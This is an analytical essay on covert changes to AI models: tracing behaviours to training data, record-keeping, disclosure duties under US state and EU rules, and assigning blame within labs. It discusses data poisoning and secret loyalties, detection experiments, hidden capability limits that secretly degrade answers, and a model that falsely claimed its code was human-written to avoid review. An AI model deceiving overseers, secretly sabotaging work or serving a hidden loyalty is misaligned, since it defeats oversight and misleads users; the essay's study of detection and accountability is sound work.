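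### Tracing a habit back to its cause

Training data is much easier to search once somebody knows what the odd behaviour is. For example, after GPT-5.1 came out, users complained that it was too familiar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" in a few responses asked for it to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch.

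The number didn't alarm anyone at the time. When GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins much more often, staff broke the usage figures down by personality setting and found the mentions concentrated in "Nerdy". They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare how each reward signal had scored answers the model wrote during training. For the same task, they compared answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers that didn't. The signal for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets.

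Staff measured how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions, to find out whether the habit had spread from there. The two rates rose in nearly the same proportion. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples then found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as well as goblins, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

Every step relied on records OpenAI had saved, including usage figures by setting, answers from training, their scores and the training examples. It also helped that "goblin" is a rare word, since searching three hundred thousand conversations for a common word like "train" would bring up thousands of innocent ones.

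Training data attribution can help when there is no telltale word. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes two approaches. Verbatim attribution finds text the model has memorised by searching the training data for passages that match its output almost word for word. Gradient-based attribution estimates how much each training example influenced a given behaviour. The model that prefers trains isn't repeating memorised text, so only a gradient-based search could find the cause. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) explains that this is difficult because the effect of one example is spread over so many weights that the signal is faint.

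The search can be cheap, however. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes a search for the cause of an unwanted habit in OLMo 2 7B, an open model that answered some harmful requests it should have refused. The researchers ranked all 378,341 examples in one of its post-training datasets, about as many as in the train example. This cost between $30 and $500, depending on the method. To test the result, they changed the data based on the ranking, retrained the model from a saved copy and measured the habit again. The search would cost more for a much larger model, but a company that spends millions on a training run could easily afford it.

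They chose OLMo because they needed its post-training data, its training software and the copies saved during training, and no other recent, competitive open model came with all of these. So for most models, only a developer that has kept this material can run the test.

Labs could also prepare for such searches during training. *Traceprop* (2026) points out that the training program already computes each example's effect on the weights and then discards it. Recovering it later takes one or two more passes through the whole dataset, which often takes more computation than the fine-tuning did. Saving a compressed version during training avoids the extra passes.

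### The records to keep

An investigation of the customer's complaint would need to answer these questions:

| Question | Record that answers it |
|---|---|
| When did the behaviour begin? | Copies of earlier releases, so that staff can put the same travel questions to each |
| Did the servers run the approved model and prompt? | Fingerprints from the release, and a log of what the servers loaded |
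| What went into the training run? | The exact dataset, reward signals, settings and code |
| Who added the travel conversations, and what did they say they were for? | The history of the dataset, with the origin and stated purpose of each batch |
| Did that batch cause the behaviour? | The training software and the copy of the model from just before the run, so that staff can train again without the batch |
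| Has anybody altered these records? | A second copy in the hands of someone who doesn't run the training |

Signed checkpoints and data records, which a lab might keep anyway to prevent tampering, help more after a secret change than any inspection of the finished model because they record what people did. A perfect audit could establish that the model prefers trains, and even that the preference came from training. But it could not establish whether a researcher planted the preference, a contractor happened to like railways, or a reward signal favoured long, scenic journeys, because the model might behave the same way in all three cases. The history of the dataset would at least distinguish them and identify someone the lab could ask.

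Researchers can examine an old copy of a model years later with better methods, but they cannot examine a dataset that the lab has deleted.

Even good records may miss data that someone adds by a route the lab doesn't track. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects certain disguised forms of poisoned data. They think investigators may find the responsible examples more easily when they already know which behaviour they want to explain, but they list this as an open problem. Records would also show that the researcher added the conversations, but not that she meant harm, since she could say that she likes trains and thought the advice was good.

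Outside investigators depend on what the lab shows them, so even a lab with excellent records can prevent others from learning much from them. METR's investigation of the breach at Hugging Face consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. They had seven questions agreed in advance, could not question the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report.

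Nobody yet knows how complete the records must be to expose a skilled attacker. Forethought proposes testing this with experiments in which one team tries to give a model a secret loyalty and another tries to detect it. In some rounds the detecting team would have a full, tamper-proof record of the training data, and in others only the finished model. If the detecting team loses, the researchers would gradually give it more help, such as extra computing power or knowledge of where the data came from, until it wins reliably. The author would put about 55% of new research effort into the case where labs don't track the data, since the risk there is higher and could arrive sooner, and about 40% into the case where they do.

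In January 2026 the author guessed that tests from outside could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time, but expected this could change as models got better at keeping secrets.

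## Who has to be told of a change?

Suppose the lab uses its records to trace the bias to the researcher and her three hundred conversations about trains. It now knows it has been selling a model with a bias that nobody approved, and it has to decide what to tell its own staff, the customer who complained, the other customers, the authorities and the public. These groups relied on the model in different ways, so they need different information at different times.

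### Colleagues

Colleagues need to know first because they have been vouching for the model, and a covert change may have made their statements false. Some tested it, some answer customers' questions, and some wrote its system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release.

The lab can tell everyone who needs to know about an ordinary change before it takes effect, and change control does most of this automatically. Telling people about a covert change is harder because the person responsible may be among them, as Tian Keyu allegedly was at ByteDance. A lab that suspects tampering should therefore first tell only a few people, including at least one from outside the team, and copy the logs before anyone else hears of it.

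That secrecy should be short, because while it lasts other staff build on corrupted work, and some may blame themselves for the failures. Once the lab has removed the suspect's access, it should tell everyone who used the model, including anyone who used it to write training data for the next model.

Colleagues also need to know who or what wrote a change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a case in which Mythos 5 "attempted to claim its code came from a human to avoid a second review". A lab can guard against this by having its systems record the author from the login, so an agent never fills in that field itself.

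### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Users can't expect a notice of every change, since labs adjust their models constantly and few people would read the notices. But users need to know when a change makes the product worse for them in a way they can't detect, because otherwise they will look for the fault in their own work. In June 2026 Anthropic planned a change of this kind and then abandoned it.

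Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but adds extra safeguards. Classifiers, programs that sort requests by topic, look for dangerous requests about biology, chemistry or hacking, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier in Anthropic's apps flagged such a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice.

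Anthropic treated requests for help with building rival models differently. Fable 5 would still answer them, but less well. Interconnects' critical post *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* preserves the original passage from the system card. The passage covered tasks such as building the systems that prepare pre-training data, training a model across many machines, or designing AI chips. Anthropic would weaken the answers by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or retraining a small part of the model. According to the passage, which Willison (2026) also quotes, these safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

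Anthropic's stated reason was that it feared speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, but that would not stop people willing to break the terms.

The passage about the limits was one paragraph in a 319-page document, and readers found it within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Many AI researchers were furious anyway. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the suspicion that labs use safety to justify monopoly.

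Anthropic reversed the policy by the next day and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It still restricts this kind of help, but openly. In its apps, these requests go to the latest Opus model, and users learn which model answered. Developers who use Claude through the API get a refusal with a machine-readable reason, unless they have chosen to let another model answer.

In a statement to developers, reproduced in Willison's post of 11 June, Anthropic explained why it had hidden the limits. People can probe a visible safeguard, for example by rewording a request until the notice stops appearing, so it must be robust, and that takes time. Anthropic could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly and ship it quickly with few false positives (innocent requests caught by mistake). The trade-off is real, and a spokesperson told Fortune that users might see more false positives after the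 change.

### Does approval from above cure the concealment?

Anthropic staff designed the Fable 5 limits, the company adopted them as policy, and the system card described them, so they were not a covert change within the company. Anthropic had also shown Claude models internal documents about the limits and interviewed the models. Mythos 5 raised concerns, and Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by the launch.

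This openness inside the company helped when outsiders objected. Somebody at Anthropic knew exactly what the limits were and had the authority to replace them, and the company did so in less than two days.

But a company's approval only determines who may decide on a change, and doesn't mean that the people it misleads have agreed to it. A bank may keep its fraud rules secret, but it tells the customer when it stops a payment, rather than sending half the money and reporting that the payment went through. Anthropic was entitled to refuse to help its competitors, and a refusal would have let them go elsewhere. But they may lose weeks if they get a deliberately poor answer that looks like the model's best effort.

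Anthropic's best defence was that it had published the policy. Anyone who read the system card would know that Fable 5 weakened some answers, but not which ones. If a university researcher asked Fable 5 why her training program kept crashing and got a useless reply, she couldn't tell whether the question was too hard or a classifier had mistaken her for a competitor, so she wouldn't know to complain. Users therefore had no way to check Anthropic's claim that there were few false positives.

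Hidden limits also make real tampering harder to notice. In the same system card, Anthropic considers the risk that a misaligned model might undermine research at other AI developers. To those developers, such sabotage would have looked the same as Anthropic's own hidden limits, and so would an employee secretly adding another topic to the list. If a lab always tells users when it limits an answer, an unexplained bad answer is at least a reason to investigate.

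The company that approved the limits also stood to gain from them. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research while restricting others. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on LessWrong, defends the restriction as legitimate whether the motive was safety, competition or both, but calls the original approach of hiding it a serious mistake. Willison would rather Anthropic dropped the restriction. The LessWrong post seems right on both points, because people can argue with an open restriction or take their business elsewhere, even if the restriction serves the company that set it.

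Anthropic's treatment of biology and hacking further weakens the case for secrecy, because users saw a notice there even though the dangers were more immediate. Hidden limits are easier to justify for a few days while staff investigate an account that the lab has already caught attacking its systems, since a notice would prompt the attacker to open another account. Someone should still approve and log these limits.

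The same reasoning applies to the line in Grok's prompt that shielded Musk and Trump in February 2025. If every manager at xAI had approved it, the line would have been company policy, but users who asked Grok who spread the most misinformation would have been just as misled.

### What labs must report to regulators

The law would not have forced Anthropic to tell the affected users. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report, which can be a system card, with each new frontier model (one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) or substantially modified version. The report must include any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on use. The original paragraph arguably met that requirement, and none of the published duties requires a developer to notify the people whose answers it weakened.

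Developers must also report what the law calls critical safety incidents. The text of the statute, the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that comes to pass;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
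- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

New York and Illinois copied this list almost word for word, and differ from California mainly in how quickly a developer must report. California allows 15 days from discovery. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours from when a developer decides that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. New York's wording suits covert changes better, because a lab can suspect tampering long before it can prove it. Under California's rule, the lab might argue that it discovered nothing until its investigation ended. The Illinois deadline also runs from reasonable belief and, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), is also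 72 hours.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets reporting deadlines by how severe the incident is. The table shows whether each set of rules would have required xAI to report the "white genocide" edit to Grok's prompt, if the rules had applied in May 2025 and Grok had counted as a frontier model.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
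|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Binds developers that sign it |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| If there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | Depends on severity |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | The European AI Office |
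| Was the Grok edit reportable? | No | No | No | Probably not |

The Grok edit doesn't meet any part of the American definition. Someone changed a system prompt, which isn't a model weight because the three states define a weight as a number that training adjusts. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and offensive replies about South Africa fall far short of a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. The model didn't deceive its developer either, since it was a person who got round xAI's review.

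The answer is less clear in the EU, where a serious incident under the AI Act can include a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, as well as death or serious harm. Someone could argue that pushing racial propaganda at users was such a breach. They would have to name the rule and show that the replies broke it, which would be difficult for a false claim about farm murders.

xAI published its explanation nearly two days after the edit, within even New York's limit, so a legal duty to report would not have made it any quicker. Regulators would not have learned much more from a report either. The three states require the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement and whether the incident involved internal use. They don't require the company to say who had access, how the change got past review or what it has done to prevent another. All three states also exempt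 these reports from their public records laws, so if xAI had reported only to a state office, Grok's users would have known less than xAI told them.

### Altered weights that hurt nobody

The definition has a worse gap than leaving out prompts. Suppose an executive secretly has a model trained to favour his interests, and staff find out before anyone is hurt. This would be among the most serious covert changes a lab could discover, and it alters the weights. But it isn't a critical safety incident, because it has caused no death or injury. It may not count as "unauthorised" either, since the statutes don't define that word and the person who ordered the change runs the company.

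If an AI agent had altered the model instead, by deceiving the developer, the lab might have to report it even without an injury, provided the episode showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law is therefore stricter when a model deceives the developer than when an engineer does so to make the same change.

Legislators had reasons for a high threshold. Labs alter models all the time, and if every skipped approval were an incident, a small state office would receive thousands of trivial reports. A narrower rule could avoid that by covering only unauthorised changes, to weights or to instructions, that their maker concealed and that reached the public. It could define "unauthorised" by the company's written procedure, so that the rule would also cover an executive who bypassed it. The Grok edit would probably have qualified. The three hundred conversations about trains would have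 qualified too, which seems a little excessive, but one short report is a small burden.

California's yearly review may not by itself lead to a new definition of an incident. Under SB 53, the state's technology department is asked to recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but the definition of an incident isn't on that list. New York's office has more freedom. It can issue rules, according to the sponsor's announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate), and its yearly report must include any recommended changes to the act.

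### What labs promise about insiders

The three states do address insiders in a separate requirement. Each requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This duty applies even if no one gets hurt, but it doesn't mention prompts or released weights.

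California and New York also leave developers to decide how much to promise. Both states require companies to describe their practices and follow their own plan, but set no minimum standard for it (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*). New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for its first failure to comply with its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later one. This makes precise promises risky. A lab that promises that two people will approve every change to the weights breaks that promise the first time one person makes a change alone, while a lab that promises "appropriate controls" could hardly break its promise.

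The companies' statements about insiders differ mainly in how precise they are. The passage Delaney and colleagues quote from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards that are robust to malicious actors, "either internal or external", but doesn't give a way to tell whether OpenAI has achieved this. The passage they cite from Google DeepMind's framework concerns AI insiders and gives examples of safeguards for important internal uses in which a model might undermine human control.

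Anthropic has been more specific about the limits of its security. In its February 2026 risk report, it put sophisticated insiders outside the scope of its current security standard, because defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". In June it kept the same standard for Mythos 5, and acknowledged in the system card that a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of getting at the model's unrestricted biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. These admissions are more useful to a customer than a promise of robustness, because they identify the attackers the company doesn't expect to stop.

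xAI's framework of December 2025 deals with theft of the weights and neglects tampering. Meta was among the companies that signed the commitments made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, along with the other four. Delaney and colleagues count insider threats among the dangers that those commitments recognise, but recognising a danger is much less than describing a defence against it.

The EU code is firmer. Its signatories must protect against insider threats, including sabotage by models, and describe to the European AI Office all the security measures they have in place. They must also describe how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, which matters because a tampered model could pass on its behavior. When the code came out in July 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, but must still satisfy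 the AI Act by other means.

Few outsiders check any of this. Anthropic runs most of its evaluations itself and brings in external testers for some, but the testers mainly examine what the model does. Nobody can find out by talking to the model whether a member of staff could alter it unnoticed.

### Telling regulators in confidence

Delaney and colleagues, writing for IAPS in April 2026, proposed that developers fill this gap by reporting on the risks of the models they use internally. These models are often more capable than the public ones and sometimes have no safety filters. For each model, the developer would argue that neither the model nor an insider has the means, motive and opportunity to do serious harm.

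The developer would tell a regulator how many employees and contractors can query the model, retrain it or access its weights, and how many can use versions without filters. It would describe its background checks, logging and rules for approval by more than one person. It would also list every case of staff breaking security rules, with or without proven bad intent, and report how many people it had flagged as a concern. The last two items are unusual because they would show how the defences worked in practice as well as how the lab designed them.

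Under the proposal, a developer would send an update within 14 days if a new model or a serious incident undermined its earlier argument. Otherwise, it would send a report every three months. Each report should include the strongest arguments against its own conclusion. The proposal treats a system prompt update as a minor change that doesn't by itself require a new report, which is sensible for an internal tool but would be a poor rule for a public bot like Grok.

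The section on insiders would go to regulators in a separate, confidential annex, because details of access rules, monitoring and vetting could help a malicious employee. Companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests (staged break-ins) for the same reason. This is a good argument for hiding some details, such as which behaviour triggers an alert, but a weak one for hiding the rules themselves. If a lab announces that two people must approve any change to the weights, a would-be saboteur learns little that he wouldn't find out in his first week at work, and customers learn of a commitment they could hold the lab to.

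Another weakness of confidential reports is that company officers write them, and an executive who has tampered with a model will not list himself as an insider of concern. The proposal acknowledges that reporting is not enough by itself and that its value depends on whether regulators can assess what they receive.

From January 2028, Illinois will require a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with its framework, including the part about insiders and unreleased weights. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff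 have the power to enforce them. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

The developer still chooses the auditor. It may also require auditors to read the documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a redacted version and send the same version to the state, so the auditor may know things that the regulator doesn't. The audit only checks whether the company complies with its framework, so if the company has promised nothing about system prompts, the auditor has nothing to test in that area.

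### The public

The public will get the least from these laws. California's first yearly summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's a year after that. All three will contain only anonymised, combined information, so a reader won't be able to tell which chatbot an incident involved or whether it affected an answer they relied on.

Yet outsiders noticed the Grok edits and found the paragraph about Fable 5, in each case because they had something specific to read. The public therefore needs labs to publish accounts of particular incidents. OpenAI's explanation of its goblins and Anthropic's report on the faults in its programming tool are good models. They describe what changed and when, why checks missed it, and how staff found the cause. But nobody had hidden anything in those cases, which made them easier to write about. xAI's May 2025 statement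 covered an unauthorized change, and it left out how the person who made it got past review.

For the model that prefers trains, a short notice would be enough. The lab could give the dates, explain that an unapproved batch of training data had biased the model's travel advice, and describe what it had done about the gap in review. It wouldn't have to name the researcher. It should write separately to the customer who complained, since he was right and may have spent money because of the advice.

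Published notices need change control too. When Anthropic replaced the Fable 5 limits, it added a dated entry to the system card's changelog, explained that it had rewritten the description, and kept a section on the concerns Claude models had raised about the first version. That is better than most companies do. But the rewritten card describes the original limits only as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". It no longer includes the paragraph that caused the outcry, so people who want to read what Anthropic first told them have to look on critics' blogs.

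## Who should answer for a secret change?

A lab can tell the public about a biased model without naming the researcher who caused the bias, but it still has to decide who should answer for the bias. The researcher is rarely the only person who might be responsible. Other people approved her data and decided how much time reviewers would get, and someone may have known for months that the checks were weak.

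*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) borrows a definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens, in which people are accountable when they have to explain themselves to a *forum*, a group entitled to question them, judge them and perhaps penalise them. For a secret change, the forum could be the team, the board, a regulator or the customers who got bad answers. A manager may owe all of them an explanation without deserving a penalty.

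### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*, the difficulty of saying who is morally responsible for the result of a decision when many officials contributed to it in different ways. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum found the same problem in software, where separate groups write the parts of a program and nobody makes all the decisions. She added that developers excuse harm as the result of unavoidable "bugs", people blame the computer, and software companies disclaim liability in their terms of use.

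Cooper and colleagues, who include Nissenbaum, think machine learning has made these problems harder. One group of people chooses the data and another trains the model, and the second group may start from a model that dozens of strangers built at another company. A bias can enter with the data and grow at every later stage. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing the bias as a technical challenge that people can meet.

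Knowing who made a change doesn't settle who should answer for it. Suppose a lab sells an assistant that small businesses use for bookkeeping. Training penalizes the model for sounding sure when it is wrong. An engineer thinks this makes the assistant too hesitant and proposes halving the penalty. The testers ask for two more weeks to check the effect. She considers this overcautious and halves the penalty anyway, using an old administrator account that can still edit reward settings. She labels the edit "routine clean-up". It needs a second person's approval, and a colleague with forty requests waiting approves it without opening it.

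Eight months earlier, the security team warned the engineer's manager that the account was still live. He put it on a list of things to fix after the launch. The head of research then brought the launch forward and told staff that reviews must not delay it. The new assistant gives several hundred firms the wrong tax deadline, and they pay fines.

*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) gives two tests for whether a person is responsible for such an outcome. The person's act or failure to act must have been one of its causes, and the person must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. All four people in the lab pass the first test. Without the engineer there would have been no edit, and it would probably have been stopped if the reviewer had read the request, the manager had closed the account or the head of research had allowed time for testing.

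They will all have excuses. The reviewer can say that he didn't know what he was approving, but finding out was his job, and Thompson holds that ignorance doesn't excuse people who were negligent in being ignorant. The manager can say that he never expected this particular engineer to misuse the account, but it is enough that he should have known somebody might. The head of research can say that a rival was about to launch and she had no choice, but she could have launched on time with the old, tested settings. People who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked their options, like Aristotle's sea captain, who had to throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship.

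The engineer might add that somebody else on the team would have done it if she hadn't. Thompson points out that if this excuse works for her, it works for each of the others, and then nobody is responsible.

He admits that his approach has a limit. In a large disaster, all the individual faults added together can look small beside the harm. So he wants organisations to assign *design responsibility* in advance, by giving named people the job of watching how the organisation works and fixing its weaknesses. In the bookkeeping lab, one person could own the list of accounts that can alter training, so that everybody knows whom to ask if an old account stays open.

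### Error, bad habits, recklessness and concealment

Industries that deal with fatal accidents have thought about blame for longer than AI labs have. Their main idea is the *just culture*. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, the psychologist James Reason (1997) defines it as an atmosphere of trust in which an organisation encourages people to report safety problems, including their own errors, and people know which behaviour is acceptable and which is not.

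The practical argument against punishing every mistake is that a pilot who expects a penalty will not report an error, and the airline can't fix a hazard it hasn't heard of. In the United States, pilots who report an inadvertent violation to a NASA scheme within ten days generally avoid a penalty if there was no crime or accident and they meet certain other conditions. The scheme received about 400 reports a month at first and more than 2,000 a month by the mid-1990s. British Airways made its pilots a similar promise. Their reports more than trebled between 1990 and 1995, and the number describing severe or high risks fell by two thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. That fall could have other causes, but one would not expect it if leniency had made pilots careless.

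Reason also rejects a policy of never blaming anyone, because sabotage and reckless rule-breaking deserve sanctions and an organisation that excused them would lose its credibility with everyone else. In his foreword to GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide for airlines and air traffic controllers, he estimates that organisations judge only about 10% of the acts that contribute to bad events to be culpable. If so, staff can report the rest without fear.

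David Marx brought the idea to hospitals in *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* (2001). He separates human error, negligence (failing to see a risk that one should have seen), recklessness (seeing a serious risk and ignoring it) and knowing violation of a rule. Hospitals have since simplified this. In a chart from the University of Maryland Medical System (UMMS), staff console a person who slipped, coach one who took a risky shortcut and discipline one who was reckless.

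One of Marx's examples closely resembles a secret change. A hospital requires two technologists to check each unit of blood before it leaves the laboratory. A technologist doesn't get on with her supervisor, the only other person available, so she forges an absent colleague's initials and sends the blood out. It is the right blood, and the patient is fine. Marx still classes this as reckless, because she knew why the second check existed and skipped it.

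The engineer who labelled her edit "routine clean-up" did much the same. If the lab judged only her belief about the penalty, it would treat her fairly leniently. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021) summarises a later version of Marx's scheme, in which *at-risk behaviour* is a choice whose risk the person doesn't see or wrongly thinks is justified, and the remedy is coaching. She sincerely thought the testers were overcautious, but she chose the misleading label deliberately, because she expected an accurate one to make people look.

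It therefore makes sense for a lab to judge the change and the concealment separately. Someone who hides an honest mistake should answer for hiding it, while someone who skips a review and reports it the next morning should answer at most for skipping the review.

This is also a better place to draw the line than rule-breaking in general. Marx reports that at one US airline, more than half of aircraft maintenance mishaps involved a knowing violation of company policy. Most of these violations were habits shared among the staff, who didn't realise how much risk they added. If a company punishes every knowing violation, employees will say they followed the procedure even when they didn't, and managers won't find out that it is being ignored. AI labs probably have many such habits, given how much code people now approve without comment.

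The aviation rule excludes deliberate violations, but a lab could go further and offer a lighter penalty, though not immunity, to anyone who reports their own secret change before others find it. Someone might abuse the offer by making a change, benefiting from it and confessing later. But a researcher who will be dismissed either way has a strong reason to keep quiet while the model stays in use, and the people who rely on the model are better off if she confesses early.

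Finally, Marx argues that discipline should depend on what people did, not on how badly it turned out. A Texas hospital used to give nurses points for medication errors, with 5 if nobody came to harm and 70 if the patient died. A nurse with more than 55 points could lose the job. A drunk nurse whose patient escaped harm might get fewer than 20 points, while a careful nurse whose single slip killed someone might get more than 80. By the same reasoning, the engineer's conduct would have been no better if a tester had caught the model's mistake the day before release.

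### Individuals, the company or both

The bookkeeping lab could assign consequences in three ways. The duties in the table are the same in all three, but different people face the consequences when a duty is neglected.

| | Duty | Only individuals answer | Only the company answers | Both answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Propose changes under her own name and describe them truthfully | Dismissal, and perhaps a claim for the customers' losses | None, apart from new training | Loses her access and probably her job, mainly for the false label |
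| Reviewer | Read a request or decline it | A warning or dismissal | None | Coaching if others also approve unread requests, a warning if only he does |
| Manager | Close the account or tell someone who can | Probably none, as he edited nothing | None | Explains why he shelved a written warning, and may lose the role |
| Head of research | Set a schedule that leaves time for review | Probably none | Signs the apology | Explains the schedule to the board, with her bonus or post at stake |
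| Company | Pay for working controls and make somebody responsible for them | Little | Compensates customers, pays any fine, closes the account | The same, and names an owner for such accounts |

When a scheme blames individuals, the blame tends to stop at the people named in the log, because their part is easy to prove, though in principle it could also reach the manager and the head of research. Such a scheme also leaves customers without full compensation, since the engineer can't repay several hundred firms.

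This scheme gives engineers a good reason not to hide changes, and Marx is right that punishment works best on people who consciously choose what they do. It does less to improve reviewing. If reading a request properly takes fifteen minutes, forty requests take ten hours, a quarter of a normal working week. Threatening reviewers doesn't give them that time, so frightened reviewers will either delay everything or refuse to review. The effect on the manager is worse, because he learns not to let the security team warn him in writing.

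Meanwhile, the company learns almost nothing. Suppose closing the account would have cost $2,000 in staff time, and leaving it open carried a 1% chance each year of a $5 million loss to customers. The expected loss is $50,000 a year, so closing the account is worth it overall. But it isn't worth it to the company if customers bear the loss and an engineer takes the blame.

Making the company pay corrects that calculation. It also gets the customers their money, and only a company can pay the sums that large frauds require. Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle the American claims over its emissions cheating. But it is a manager who closes accounts, and he gains nothing from saving the company $50,000 if his own bonus depends on the launch date. The engineer who disguises a change only has to take a training course. Thompson objects that if only the organisation answers,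 either all its members are equally to blame or all are excused, whatever each of them did.

The mixed scheme is better because it separates two questions that the other two schemes combine. The company compensates customers according to the harm they suffered, and individuals answer according to what they knew and could have changed. By that standard, the manager's fault is more serious than the reviewer's. The reviewer was careless for a few seconds under a workload somebody else had set, while the manager had eight months, a written warning and the power to act on it.

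The mixed scheme also takes more work to run, since someone has to find out what each person knew, and people with lawyers will dispute the findings. A lab could reasonably skip this work for small matters, but it should not when a change has reached customers.

### When is "a rogue employee" a fair explanation?

After an incident, the lab's statement will probably blame one person, which is sometimes fair. If the lab could show that the engineer had stolen a colleague's password, persuaded the reviewer to join her and altered the logs, most of the blame would be hers, because she would have had to go to great lengths to get past its controls.

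In the invented case, the explanation is true but incomplete, because anyone on the team who knew about the old account could have done the same thing in a few minutes. NEBHE's *A Tech Blame Game* observes that people find one person's recklessness easier to understand than an array of unseen forces and individuals, and that looking for a single culprit may obscure serious problems. When a company blames a rogue employee, the useful question is what would stop the next one. xAI blamed an employee twice in three months in 2025. The second time, its explanation was evidence against its own review process, because it admitted that someone had got round the process but did not explain how.

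Airlines use the *substitution test* to separate bad employees from bad systems. In Vietnam Airlines' version, peers consider whether someone else equally motivated, competent and qualified could have made the same error. If so, the person who made it is probably blameless. Investigators also ask whether the system promoted a violation or whether the violation had become part of local working practice. Patient Safety Solutions describes hospital staff who turned down the volume of an alarm, which looked reckless until investigators learned that many others on the unit did it too.

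The test suits the reviewer, because if half the team approves requests unread, replacing him will achieve nothing. It doesn't suit the engineer, because colleagues can't reliably say what they would do in secret. If several of them would also have disguised the edit, that would be alarming and would hardly excuse her. When someone has concealed a change, it is more useful to ask whether others could have done the same than whether they would have.

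Blaming the system can also be an evasion. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 decided not to assign individual blame because, one of its leaders later said, a list of bad actors "would have blown the commission apart". Thompson thinks this weakened its proposals. The report described information that nobody had shared and operations that nobody had launched, but it didn't identify who should have acted, so readers couldn't tell which jobs to redesign. He accepts that an investigation needn't publish names, but thinks it has to establish who decided what. A lab could write that "the reviewer approved the request without opening it" and "the manager had received a warning eight months earlier". Colleagues would work out who these people were, but customers don't need to know.

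Who judges a case may matter as much as where the line falls between mistakes and unacceptable behaviour. *Line Drawing* (Darby, 2012), a review of Sidney Dekker's book *Just Culture*, suggests that drawing this line may not be the most important part of a just culture. In most companies, the engineer's manager would help run her disciplinary case, and he has a strong interest in a finding that she acted alone. Reason found that successful reporting schemes separate the people who collect reports from those who can punish. A lab should similarly give the investigation to somebody outside the chain of command that allowed the change.

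### When the insider runs the company

Now suppose that the head of research had wanted the penalty halved and told the engineer to call it routine clean-up. The head of research would be most responsible. The engineer would be less so, but she couldn't claim she was compelled if she could realistically have refused or gone to someone else. That depends partly on the lab, whose rules can state that nobody, at any level, may order staff to hide a change from reviewers, auditors or the board. An employee could then refuse by citing the rule, which is much easier than accusing her boss of dishonesty.

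Banerjee and Aarne count executives among the insiders who need the closest scrutiny, partly because executives can override security controls. Another reason is that if one company's AI suddenly pulled far ahead, its leaders might face "unprecedented temptation or pressure" to make the model serve them personally. A chief executive could use it to influence public debate and policy, or have it pursue his interests on its own. The line between house standards and enforced loyalty is already blurred among people, since news networks impose editorial policies and social media companies moderate what people post. Banerjee and Aarne think autonomous AI could remove that line. A plausible reason is that human employees who dislike an order can leak it, resign or work slowly, whereas a model trained to be loyal may do none of these.

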